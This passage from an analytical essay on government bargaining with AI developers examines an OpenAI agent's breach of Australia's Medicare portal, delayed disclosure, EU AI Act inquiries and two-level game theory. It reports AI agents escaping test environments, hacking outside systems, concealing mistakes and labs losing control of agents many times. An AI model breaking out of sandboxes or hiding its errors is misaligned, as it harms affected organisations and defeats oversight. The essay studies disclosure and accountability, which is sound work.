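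OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told Australia 30 days later. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, separates the two delays because they need separate explanations. During the second delay, on 1 September, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, and nobody from OpenAI raised the breach.

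At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The team used an address for members of the public to report security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, later said that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. In the email, OpenAI described what the model had done, offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and called the matter a "security vulnerability".

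Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later, and a weekend followed. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

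### Two weeks of private talks

The government needed OpenAI's help to find out what had happened. Services Australia checked its own logs against the email, but only OpenAI knew what it had asked the agent to do and what else the agent had tried. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian office on 16 September and helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for 22 September. Gallagher said that until this briefing the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

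The government also wanted to control when the public found out. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff noticed that OpenAI had just published six reports on other incidents and asked whether it would publish one on this breach. Garrett McDonald, the head of cyber security at Services Australia, replied that he would contact the company. He told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The government sought this agreement shortly before it complained of OpenAI's silence. It had ordinary reasons, since the agency was still reviewing its logs and fixing its code, but staff were also thinking about how the response would look. One of them suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, because people would ask when the institute had found out.

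Both sides had something to trade in these two weeks. OpenAI had the evidence and could publish its own version first. The government could decide how harshly to describe the breach to a public that cares a great deal about Medicare. The government got its briefing on 22 September and went public two days later. Planned or not, this order helped the government, which depended on OpenAI for the facts. Criticizing the company before the briefing might have made its lawyers more careful about what the engineers said.

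On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Altman while both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. He announced that his department would lead a review of whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI and why Australia's own agencies had missed the intrusion. A separate forensic investigation began with the Signals Directorate's help. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese said Altman had acknowledged that the company's procedures were not good enough.

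### What each side gave up

OpenAI made several concessions after the rebuke. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the company had apologized by 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry. Kwon apologized again at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood an incident. He also said it monitored models in real time during tests and was setting up a local taskforce on the risks of more capable AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

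OpenAI kept Altman away from the hearing and promised better monitoring and faster notice, which it needed anyway after a summer of similar incidents. It also told the inquiry that it would support a law on mandatory disclosure. This was a limited concession because a law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and Kwon said it would set out clear expectations for a company that had been inventing its own standard. Anthropic also told the inquiry that it would support such a law.

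Australia made concessions too, mostly in how it described the breach. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" on the day of the rebuke, and Albanese said a day later that the breach was not malicious. Gallagher admitted that her agency could have handled its inbox better. These statements were accurate and protected the government, whose own systems had failed to notice the intruder, but they made it harder to argue for severe penalties.

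Money does not seem to have played much part. Stone asked people in government how much staff time the response had taken and whether the agency had needed outside help, and nobody could say. Without that information, the government would find it hard to seek reimbursement for its costs.

OpenAI and the Australian government both had larger interests at stake than the incident. OpenAI had a local partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that still needed approval from New South Wales. A Reuters report in TimesLIVE quoted the Greens politician who chairs a state inquiry into data centres as saying that planners should consider the social harms of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked for an exemption from copyright law to train their models, which the Australian government had refused. A long dispute over Medicare could hurt OpenAI on both issues. The government wanted the investment.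 Economists put the value of Australia's data-centre construction at A$150 billion by 2030, and Marles had gone to California to discuss working together.

Voters gave the government a reason to be tough. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) cites a June Lowy Institute poll which found that 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, said that a human who did such hacking would face prosecution. The next section uses win-sets to discuss how far such pressure narrows the deals a government can accept.

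Pressure from Washington worked against tougher AI rules. The Trump administration already resented Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its levies on platforms that carry news, and it had called new Australian rules on user safety "censorship". The Reuters report says tougher AI rules might cause friction, but it doesn't mention any American demand over the breach itself. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thought the Australian government either did not expect a backlash or had decided that local opinion mattered more. The government's announcement in November is consistent with his view.

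### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI had published its own disclosure rules on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers model behavior that its developers did not intend. Employees flag possible cases, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate them and whether to tell the public. Reports that are ready should appear within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation should appear within 12.

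A third track is for complex cases, particularly those that affect outsiders. Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on this track. OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice of such cases "as soon as possible", which sets no deadline. Caution is reasonable, since announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it would help other attackers. But the lack of a deadline makes the framework loosest for the incidents that governments care about most.

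The six reports that came with the framework covered milder behaviour, such as models concealing mistakes or uploading files to the internet in order to cite them. They did not include the Medicare breach. OpenAI had already told the victim, if clumsily, and the portal had gone offline only the day before. But a reader of the six reports had no way to know this, and from outside the omission looks just like Dye's model, in which the company publishes the mild cases and keeps the worst to itself. OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not indicate how often its models misbehave, so they give little help in estimating what else there might be.

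The framework improves on what came before. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI publicly discussed another case of unintended behaviour only after Reuters had written about it, and then conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand. With fixed deadlines, a case that OpenAI knows about should appear within days on the two faster tracks, so outsiders can infer more from silence, at least on those tracks. They still cannot check how OpenAI assigns cases to tracks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI said in its announcement that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Such criteria would help if someone outside the company could apply them.

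### Australia changes the rules

On 10 November the Australian government published the 18 recommendations of its review and accepted all of them, but did not publish the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The recommendations would require misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents to be reported within a time limit. The government also announced a new regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), penalties would apply for breaking the new security and safety obligations, refusing independent checks of models, or failing to notify the government "rapidly". The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

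Until then, developers could choose whether to tell the government, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the expected fine for hiding an incident was close to zero, so the government could not encourage reporting by offering a lower one. Reporting brought OpenAI public criticism, a parliamentary hearing and a new regulator, while a developer in the same position that kept quiet might have faced none of these.

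The new plan contains most of the measures their model supports. It sets a penalty for hiding, and the independent checks should raise the chance of catching a developer that hides. If that chance rose from one in five to one in two, hiding would cost an average of $50 million in the earlier example, and the government could charge a developer that reports as much as $49 million while keeping reporting less costly than hiding. The review also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* predicts that companies that report in time will get some relief from penalties.

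It is unclear how much relief a developer would get. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention limits on how the government may use the information in a company's report. The review also recommended considering a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. An honest report would be good evidence for that charge. Unless the law settles the matter beforehand, a developer deciding whether to report faces the commitment problem from the last section, in which an official promises leniency but a prosecutor is free to ignore the promise.

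These plans probably pose no threat to OpenAI itself. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law, and Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government was the victim, so the lack of a report was largely its own choice. The charges that Albanese had raised as a possibility in September were therefore never brought, and OpenAI's concessions must have had other causes, such as its reputation and its hopes for business in Australia.

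### Why did it take 84 days?

The 84 days between the break-in and the email could reflect strategic silence, slow detection or poor communication inside OpenAI.

Slow detection explains the first 54 days well. OpenAI began to review its agents' past behaviour only after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and security staff had billions of test and training runs to go through. The company could not hide behaviour it had not noticed, but it had some control over how much it noticed. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned months before July that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that their warnings went unheeded.

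In Dye's model, a developer gains nothing on average by not looking for evidence of harm, because the government's estimate of the harm averages 50 in the example either way. Real developers save money by not looking, and they avoid having to decide whom to tell about a break-in. So slow detection can be a choice, even if nobody at OpenAI chose to miss this breach.

The remaining 30 days are harder to explain. By 11 August OpenAI knew that its agent had been inside an Australian government system. Kwon said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company also said it had wanted more facts first, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported. The choice of inbox supports Kwon's explanation.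 Security researchers who find a flaw in a website normally write to the address the owner provides for such reports, and OpenAI's staff did the same, even though their own agent had used the flaw.

Staff at Services Australia also treated the breach as a technical matter, rated it low and spent days checking the facts before anyone told the prime minister. When Gallagher's office asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew, McDonald answered that the first effort had gone into verification. The agency had no obvious reason to hide the breach from its own ministers, so an organization can lose nine days this way without meaning to. Thirty days is much longer, though, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face affair.

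Several facts suggest that OpenAI's silence was strategic. The company had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm on contract, and a senior government figure told Stone that these people had ministers' phone numbers. It also had business pending there. Its legal team helped write the email, according to a Guardian report summarized in HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, so engineers were not handling the matter alone. Altman met Marles three weeks after the discovery and did not mention it.

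But a company that wanted to hide the breach for good would not have sent the email. Australia had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have detected it. The email was also fairly candid, since it reported that the model had created a file on the server. A subtler strategy would have been to wait until exposure seemed likely and then tell the victim quietly, hoping the news would stay with the technicians. OpenAI's experience with the Reuters story, days before the email, would have given it a reason to do this. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned that way.

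Poor communication and a wish for more facts probably account for most of the 30 days. The main reason for doubt is the meeting of 1 September. Either the company had failed to tell Altman, its own chief executive, about the breach before he met the deputy head of the government concerned, or he knew and chose not to mention it. Marles said he did not know which.

OpenAI's later conduct does not settle the question. In early October, Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If the earlier problem had been detection or communication, real-time monitoring and a rule to notify at once could explain the prompt alert. Strategic calculation could also explain it, because hiding a second breach after the September rebuke would have been very risky. Anthropic's testimony the same day is similarly ambiguous. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr,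 said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach in Australia. Under the models, a developer with nothing to hide should say exactly this once people are suspicious. But the models depend on the developer being able to prove its claim, and the committee had only Orr's word.

A comparison across many incidents would be more useful. OpenAI's review back to November 2025 should produce a list of cases with dates of occurrence, discovery and notification. If detection was the problem, most of the delay will come before discovery. If communication was the problem, the delay after discovery will depend on which team handled the case and whether it knew whom to call. If OpenAI was strategically silent, the longest delays after discovery would be in the most embarrassing cases or those where it was waiting for a government's approval, and notices would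 tend to follow questions from journalists.

The most telling evidence about the Medicare breach itself would be OpenAI's internal messages between 11 August and 10 September, especially the notes its staff prepared for Altman's meeting with Marles. These documents, which OpenAI also holds, would show who knew, whether anyone proposed telling Australia sooner, and what reason they were given for waiting.

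## How do constituencies at home limit what a government can accept?

A government that bargains with an AI company needs support on its own side. If parliament rejects the settlement, or the agency that has to apply it refuses, the company has made its concessions for nothing. The political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as two-level games in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Negotiators look for a deal with each other at one level, and each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it at the other. Putnam wrote mainly about states, but he thought the same logic applied to unions bargaining with employers and to parties forming a coalition.

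### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's main example was an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. The American government wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the West recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful governments should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the Germans complained about America's oil imports and the falling dollar. At the summit, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a German stimulus worth 1% of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised to aim for 7% growth in Japan. The governments kept almost all their promises.

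Putnam argued that foreign pressure alone could not explain this. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but could not win the argument at home. Schmidt acted reluctant in public, and only his closest advisers suspected that he favoured a stimulus. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil. The summit gave each minority the extra support it needed to win. Officials in Tokyo disagreed about how much foreign pressure had mattered. One in the finance ministry attributed 70% of the decision to it, and one in the trade ministry attributed half.

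### Ratification and win-sets

Ratification is any approval, formal or informal, that a negotiator needs from people on the same side. The US Senate ratifies treaties by a vote. Putnam also counts it as a failed ratification when trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Constituents can only accept or reject a deal, because any change they make to it reopens the talks.

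A side's win-set is the set of all deals its constituents would ratify. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both sides' win-sets. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them. In Putnam's account, war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

The negotiators can also veto a deal themselves. In 1919, perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have supported the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

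When constituents refuse to ratify or carry out a deal, the negotiator breaks it without wanting to. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to breaking a promise for gain. The other side may never find out which happened, since a minister who wants to escape a promise can blame parliament. A developer that doubts a deal will pass will ask for better terms to make up for the risk, and so has a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

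### What makes a win-set large or small

The size of a win-set depends first on what constituents want and how much they would lose if talks failed. People who would lose little without a deal will accept fewer deals. A health ministry that uses a developer's models every day has more to lose from a ban than a voter who has never used them. Publicity tends to shrink a win-set because it brings in people who have little stake in keeping the developer's services. Putnam gives this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. It also helps explain why the private talks after the Medicare breach were easier for both sides than what followed the prime minister's announcement.

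But disagreement at home can make deals easier. Suppose a parliament must approve any deal, and the options are an outside audit of a developer or a long suspension of its research. If 45% of members would accept only the audit, 45% only the suspension, and 10% either one, each proposal would pass with 55% of the vote, so the government could sign whichever one the developer prefers. If 90% would accept only the audit and 10% either one, the suspension would fail, and the government could sign only the audit.

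Domestic institutions also affect the size of the win-set. Requiring the approval of two-thirds of the Senate makes the American win-set smaller than requiring a simple majority would. Strong party discipline makes a win-set larger, because the government can count on its own members. Some deals have to pass several stages. In the 1980s, a change to European farm policy needed the agreement of every member state, and each government had to satisfy its own parties and farmers. A government that can ignore its constituents can reach deals more easily, but it has more trouble getting good terms. Putnam observed that a diplomat from an entrenched dictatorship cannot plausibly claim that public opinion rules out a concession.

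Finally, negotiators can change the size of a win-set. They can make side payments, which are benefits offered to win particular supporters. The Carter administration offered public works projects to senators who were undecided about the Panama Canal treaties. A side payment is worth only as much as the support it wins, so a developer may gain less by offering everybody free access to its models than by paying for repairs at the agency whose minister is still undecided. Negotiators can also approach the other side's constituents directly. In 1977, the IMF's negotiator in Italy talked to the unions and left-wing parties, then revised the proposal to give more weight to investment and recovery while keeping its short-term demands.

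Foreign pressure can change what people at home want, which Putnam calls reverberation. In 1978, one reluctant German official came to support the stimulus because even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central bankers, backed the idea. Pressure can also cause a backlash, especially when people see the foreign government as an adversary. Putnam thought backlashes were less common, since governments avoid pressing in public when they expect one.

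### Can a constraint be an advantage?

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling noticed that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is in a strong position. If the negotiator's parliament will reject anything weaker than a certain deal, the other side has to offer that deal or get none. Political scientists call this Schelling's conjecture. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks by reminding the Panamanians that the treaty needed the votes of 67 senators. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, the weak Italian government warned that it might lose an election without a concession, and the British negotiator recalled that the warning nearly always worked.

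Suppose a government and an AI company are negotiating how strict safety rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The government's parliament will ratify 40 or more, and the company will accept 70 or less. The win-sets overlap from 40 to 70, and if the negotiators split the difference, they agree on 55.

An incident then angers the public, and parliament's minimum rises to 60. The overlap shrinks to 60–70 and its midpoint is now 65, so the government has gained 10 points without offering anything in return. But if public anger raises the minimum to 75, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no deal.

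The size of the gain depends on how the two sides bargain. In the best-known solution to bargaining problems, by the mathematician John Nash, the outcome depends on how much each negotiator would lose if the talks failed. If the government itself still regards a breakdown as equal to a deal of 40, parliament's new minimum only rules out the deals below it, and the two sides settle on 60 rather than 65. In that case, a minimum of 50 would change nothing, because it would still allow the deal of 55 that they would have made anyway.

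A constraint is riskier when the government does not know the company's limit. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be 60 or 80, and the negotiators again split any overlap evenly. If parliament's minimum is 40, they agree on 50 or 60, which averages 55. If the minimum is 60, they agree on 60 or 70, which averages 65. If the minimum is 75, half the talks fail and the other half end at 77.5. If the government still regards a failure as equal to 40, its average falls to about 59. The government therefore does better on average with a minimum of 60, although a minimum of 75 produces the strictest deals when talks succeed.

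The government also has to persuade the company that the constraint is real, because governments have a reason to exaggerate. Putnam says a negotiator ideally convinces the other side that the proposed deal is certain to pass at home and that one slightly worse for the negotiator's side would probably fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent a leading senator, Robert Byrd, to the city to make such a case, and Byrd convinced Schmidt that Congress would never accept an immediate end to the price controls but might accept one by 1981.

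### Tests of the conjecture

Later work found that constraints help less often than Schelling's examples suggest. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff, in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997), modelled a leader who negotiates a trade agreement that a legislature must ratify. A more protectionist legislature can help the leader get better terms, but only if the two want fairly similar things. The more their preferences differ, the less likely an agreement becomes. Elections add uncertainty, because the legislature that votes on a deal may not be the one the negotiators expected when they signed it. A government that negotiates with an AI company shortly before an election has the same difficulty.

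*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) studies talks in which both negotiators need approval. A constraint is then a less reliable advantage, because its effect depends on how tightly the other side is constrained. In the earlier example, suppose parliament raises its minimum from 40 to 50 and the company's shareholders lower their maximum from 70 to 60. The midpoint is still 55, so neither side has gained, but the overlap has shrunk from 30 points to 10. If both tighten their limits by another 10 points, no deal is possible.

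Putnam also edited *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (UC Press, 1993), a book of eleven case studies, with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson. Evans concluded that leaders rarely tried to limit what they could accept, and that the tactic usually failed when they did. Leaders generally prefer to keep their freedom at home, and a public they have stirred up may still oppose a deal when they want to sign it. This is the main empirical evidence against relying on the conjecture, though eleven cases that were not chosen at random cannot settle how often it holds.

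*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2010) uses archives to challenge the two-level model, which it describes as assuming that leaders in a negotiation care only that an agreement doesn't damage them at home. Putnam's theory is less strict because it also allows leaders to pursue their own idea of the national interest, as Carter did over Panama. But a model that allows more motives is harder to prove wrong. Testing it on AI incidents would require knowing, before the talks end, who must approve a deal and what they would reject.

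### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer of 2026, at first in private. On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had briefed them on the hacking incidents before making the incidents public, The Indian Express reported. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

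At that point the Commission could not yet enforce its main AI law, the AI Act. Its powers over general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make, began on 2 August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office, a department of the Commission, can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for these companies is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

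The companies therefore gave up little by giving early briefings, and may have gained some goodwill. But the briefings were incomplete. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not report it.

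The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and others covered copyright and training data. Such a request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

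The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Among other things, the AI Office wanted to know whether the companies test their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

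Virkkunen said the Commission followed up with more specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. She said the companies had been sending reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

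On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who dated the questions about the incidents to October rather than November. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet proposed a settlement, so one can only estimate what it would accept.

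### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The Commission's legal position is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. According to OpenAI's own technical report, cited in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiries as a test of whether the law covers internal models.

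The best argument for the companies is that the Act regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act relies on concepts such as "placing on the market", which are a poor fit for a model that has never gone on sale. He concluded that lawyers have reached no clear consensus on whether the Commission has power over such models.

On the other side, Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that the Act exempts a model just because they keep it in-house. Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, a requirement that would have little effect if it applied only from release. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be covered by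 the reporting duty.

The Commission has described its powers in different ways. It told Soares that developers' duties cover a model from the start of its main training run to its retirement. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing and take effect only if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

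On the broad reading, the Commission can demand changes to how a company runs all its internal tests, even if nothing has gone wrong. On the narrow one, it first has to show that an incident affected Europe, which may be why it asked the companies where each incident took place. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test. According to KultureGeek, Irregular, a testing partner of Anthropic, had made a configuration error that gave the model real internet access. Both facts would help the Commission argue that the companies had not prepared properly.

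A court ruling would affect far more than these incidents. If the Commission lost, it could be left without authority over testing, at least until the EU changed the law. If the companies lost, they would have to apply the Act to work they now treat as private research. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle and leave the legal question open. Article 93 of the Act allows this, since a company can promise safety measures and the Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter.

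### Who can constrain the Commission?

The parliament in the worked example could reject the government's deal, but the European Parliament has no vote on individual cases under the AI Act. The member states have no vote either, although their governments nominate the commissioners. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission with a two-thirds majority, but it is unlikely to do that over a settlement with two AI companies. The Commission therefore can't credibly tell OpenAI that the Parliament would block a mild deal.

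Members of the European Parliament can still make such a deal embarrassing. Four of them have complained that the AI Act leaves Europeans unprotected against "dangerous experiments", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They want the EU to revive its plans for liability rules, which would make it easier to hold developers responsible for harm.

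But the four members also weakened the Commission's bargaining position. To show that Europe needs new rules, they argued that the current Act does not apply to research, testing or development. OpenAI and Anthropic could now cite the Act's own lead negotiator to make the same argument. The Commission rejected the claim, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the rules were "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. That will make it harder for the Commission to blame a weak settlement on gaps in the law.

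The EU's Court of Justice constrains the Commission more strongly, because it can cancel a decision or reduce a fine. The court therefore determines what the Commission can expect if talks fail, though it does not ratify deals. The Act also limits what the Commission can concede. The Commission may choose whether to open a case or impose a fine, but it cannot release a company from the duty to report serious incidents. This legal duty is closer to the kind of constraint Schelling described than an angry speech in the Parliament is, because the company can read the law for itself.

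The Commission also needs enough people to enforce a deal. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and The New Indian Express reports that Benifei considers this far too few for the risks. Promises that are easy to check, such as having an outside firm confirm that test environments have no internet access, would suit a small office better than a settlement that depends on close supervision. Company boards and staff may also have to approve a settlement.

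### Pressure from Washington

The US government has no vote in Brussels, but it can make a failure to settle more damaging. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Bloomberg warns that the investigations could increase tensions, though it reports no specific American trade threat over them. But an anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

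Europe has already experienced that dependence. The US government had tightly restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and Boursorama reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. The official said the same could happen again with another model. Even a regulator that can impose large fines has much to lose from a quarrel if it needs another government's consent to examine the newest models.

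This could help the companies. Suppose that, on the 0–100 scale, the Commission would at first accept 40 or more and the companies would accept 70 or less, so the midpoint is 55. If the Commission expects a fight to bring American trade retaliation that it considers as bad as losing 15 points, it will accept 25 or more. The midpoint then falls to 47.5, so the companies get milder terms even if they never asked Washington for help.

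Open pressure could also have the opposite effect by provoking the backlash Putnam described. If American threats made European voters and politicians so angry that the Commission could not accept less than 60, the midpoint would rise to 65. There are some signs of resistance. Benifei wants Europe to build its own chips, cloud computing and publicly funded AI laboratory, and to work with countries such as Canada on rules that no single power can dictate. But those projects would take years, and the Commission has to decide about OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner.

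If the Commission does open proceedings, their scope will suggest which pressures matter most. A case about specific incidents that harmed European organizations would be easier to defend in court and in Washington, while one about how the companies run their internal tests would satisfy the Parliament more. The second kind of case would require the Commission to rely on its broad reading of the Act. Outsiders could learn less from a delay until January, since the AI Office received the companies' answers only on 24 November and may need the time to read them.

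## Who inside an AI company can block a settlement?

A chief executive who makes a promise to a government needs other people at the company to go along with it. Some have a formal veto, a legal right to refuse. Others have a practical veto, because the deal will fail or become too expensive if they don't cooperate. Putnam counted both as ratification, so a company has a win-set (the deals its own side would accept) just as a government does.

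### The board and its safety committee

OpenAI's board has an unusually clear formal veto over safety matters because Delaware and California insisted on it in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. It needed the two states' attorneys general not to object. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

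Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

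A settlement that let OpenAI resume dangerous tests with weak safeguards could therefore need the committee's approval, and the committee would probably refuse. It has much less reason to refuse a longer suspension or a stricter audit.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. They can't lawfully refuse a safety measure because it would cost shareholders too much, as an ordinary board could. This enlarges the company's win-set, the range of settlements it could accept, and takes away an excuse that would be useful in negotiations. The directors could still argue that a measure would harm the mission, for example by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

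The committee's independence is less certain. The states required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so the others can serve on both. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain was more positive and described the mission-only rule as crucial.

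### What hold do the attorneys general have?

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to give that state's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weaker right to appoint directors or a move out of California. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before any material change to the safety committee's authority. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

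These terms make it harder for OpenAI to bypass the committee that may have a vote on its settlements with other governments, but they do not give either attorney general a vote on those settlements.

The memorandum also entitles California to quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but this does not seem to have been enough. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California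 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has.

In June, an expert told Fortune (2026) that it would be no surprise if OpenAI also asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

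### Investors and Anthropic's flotation

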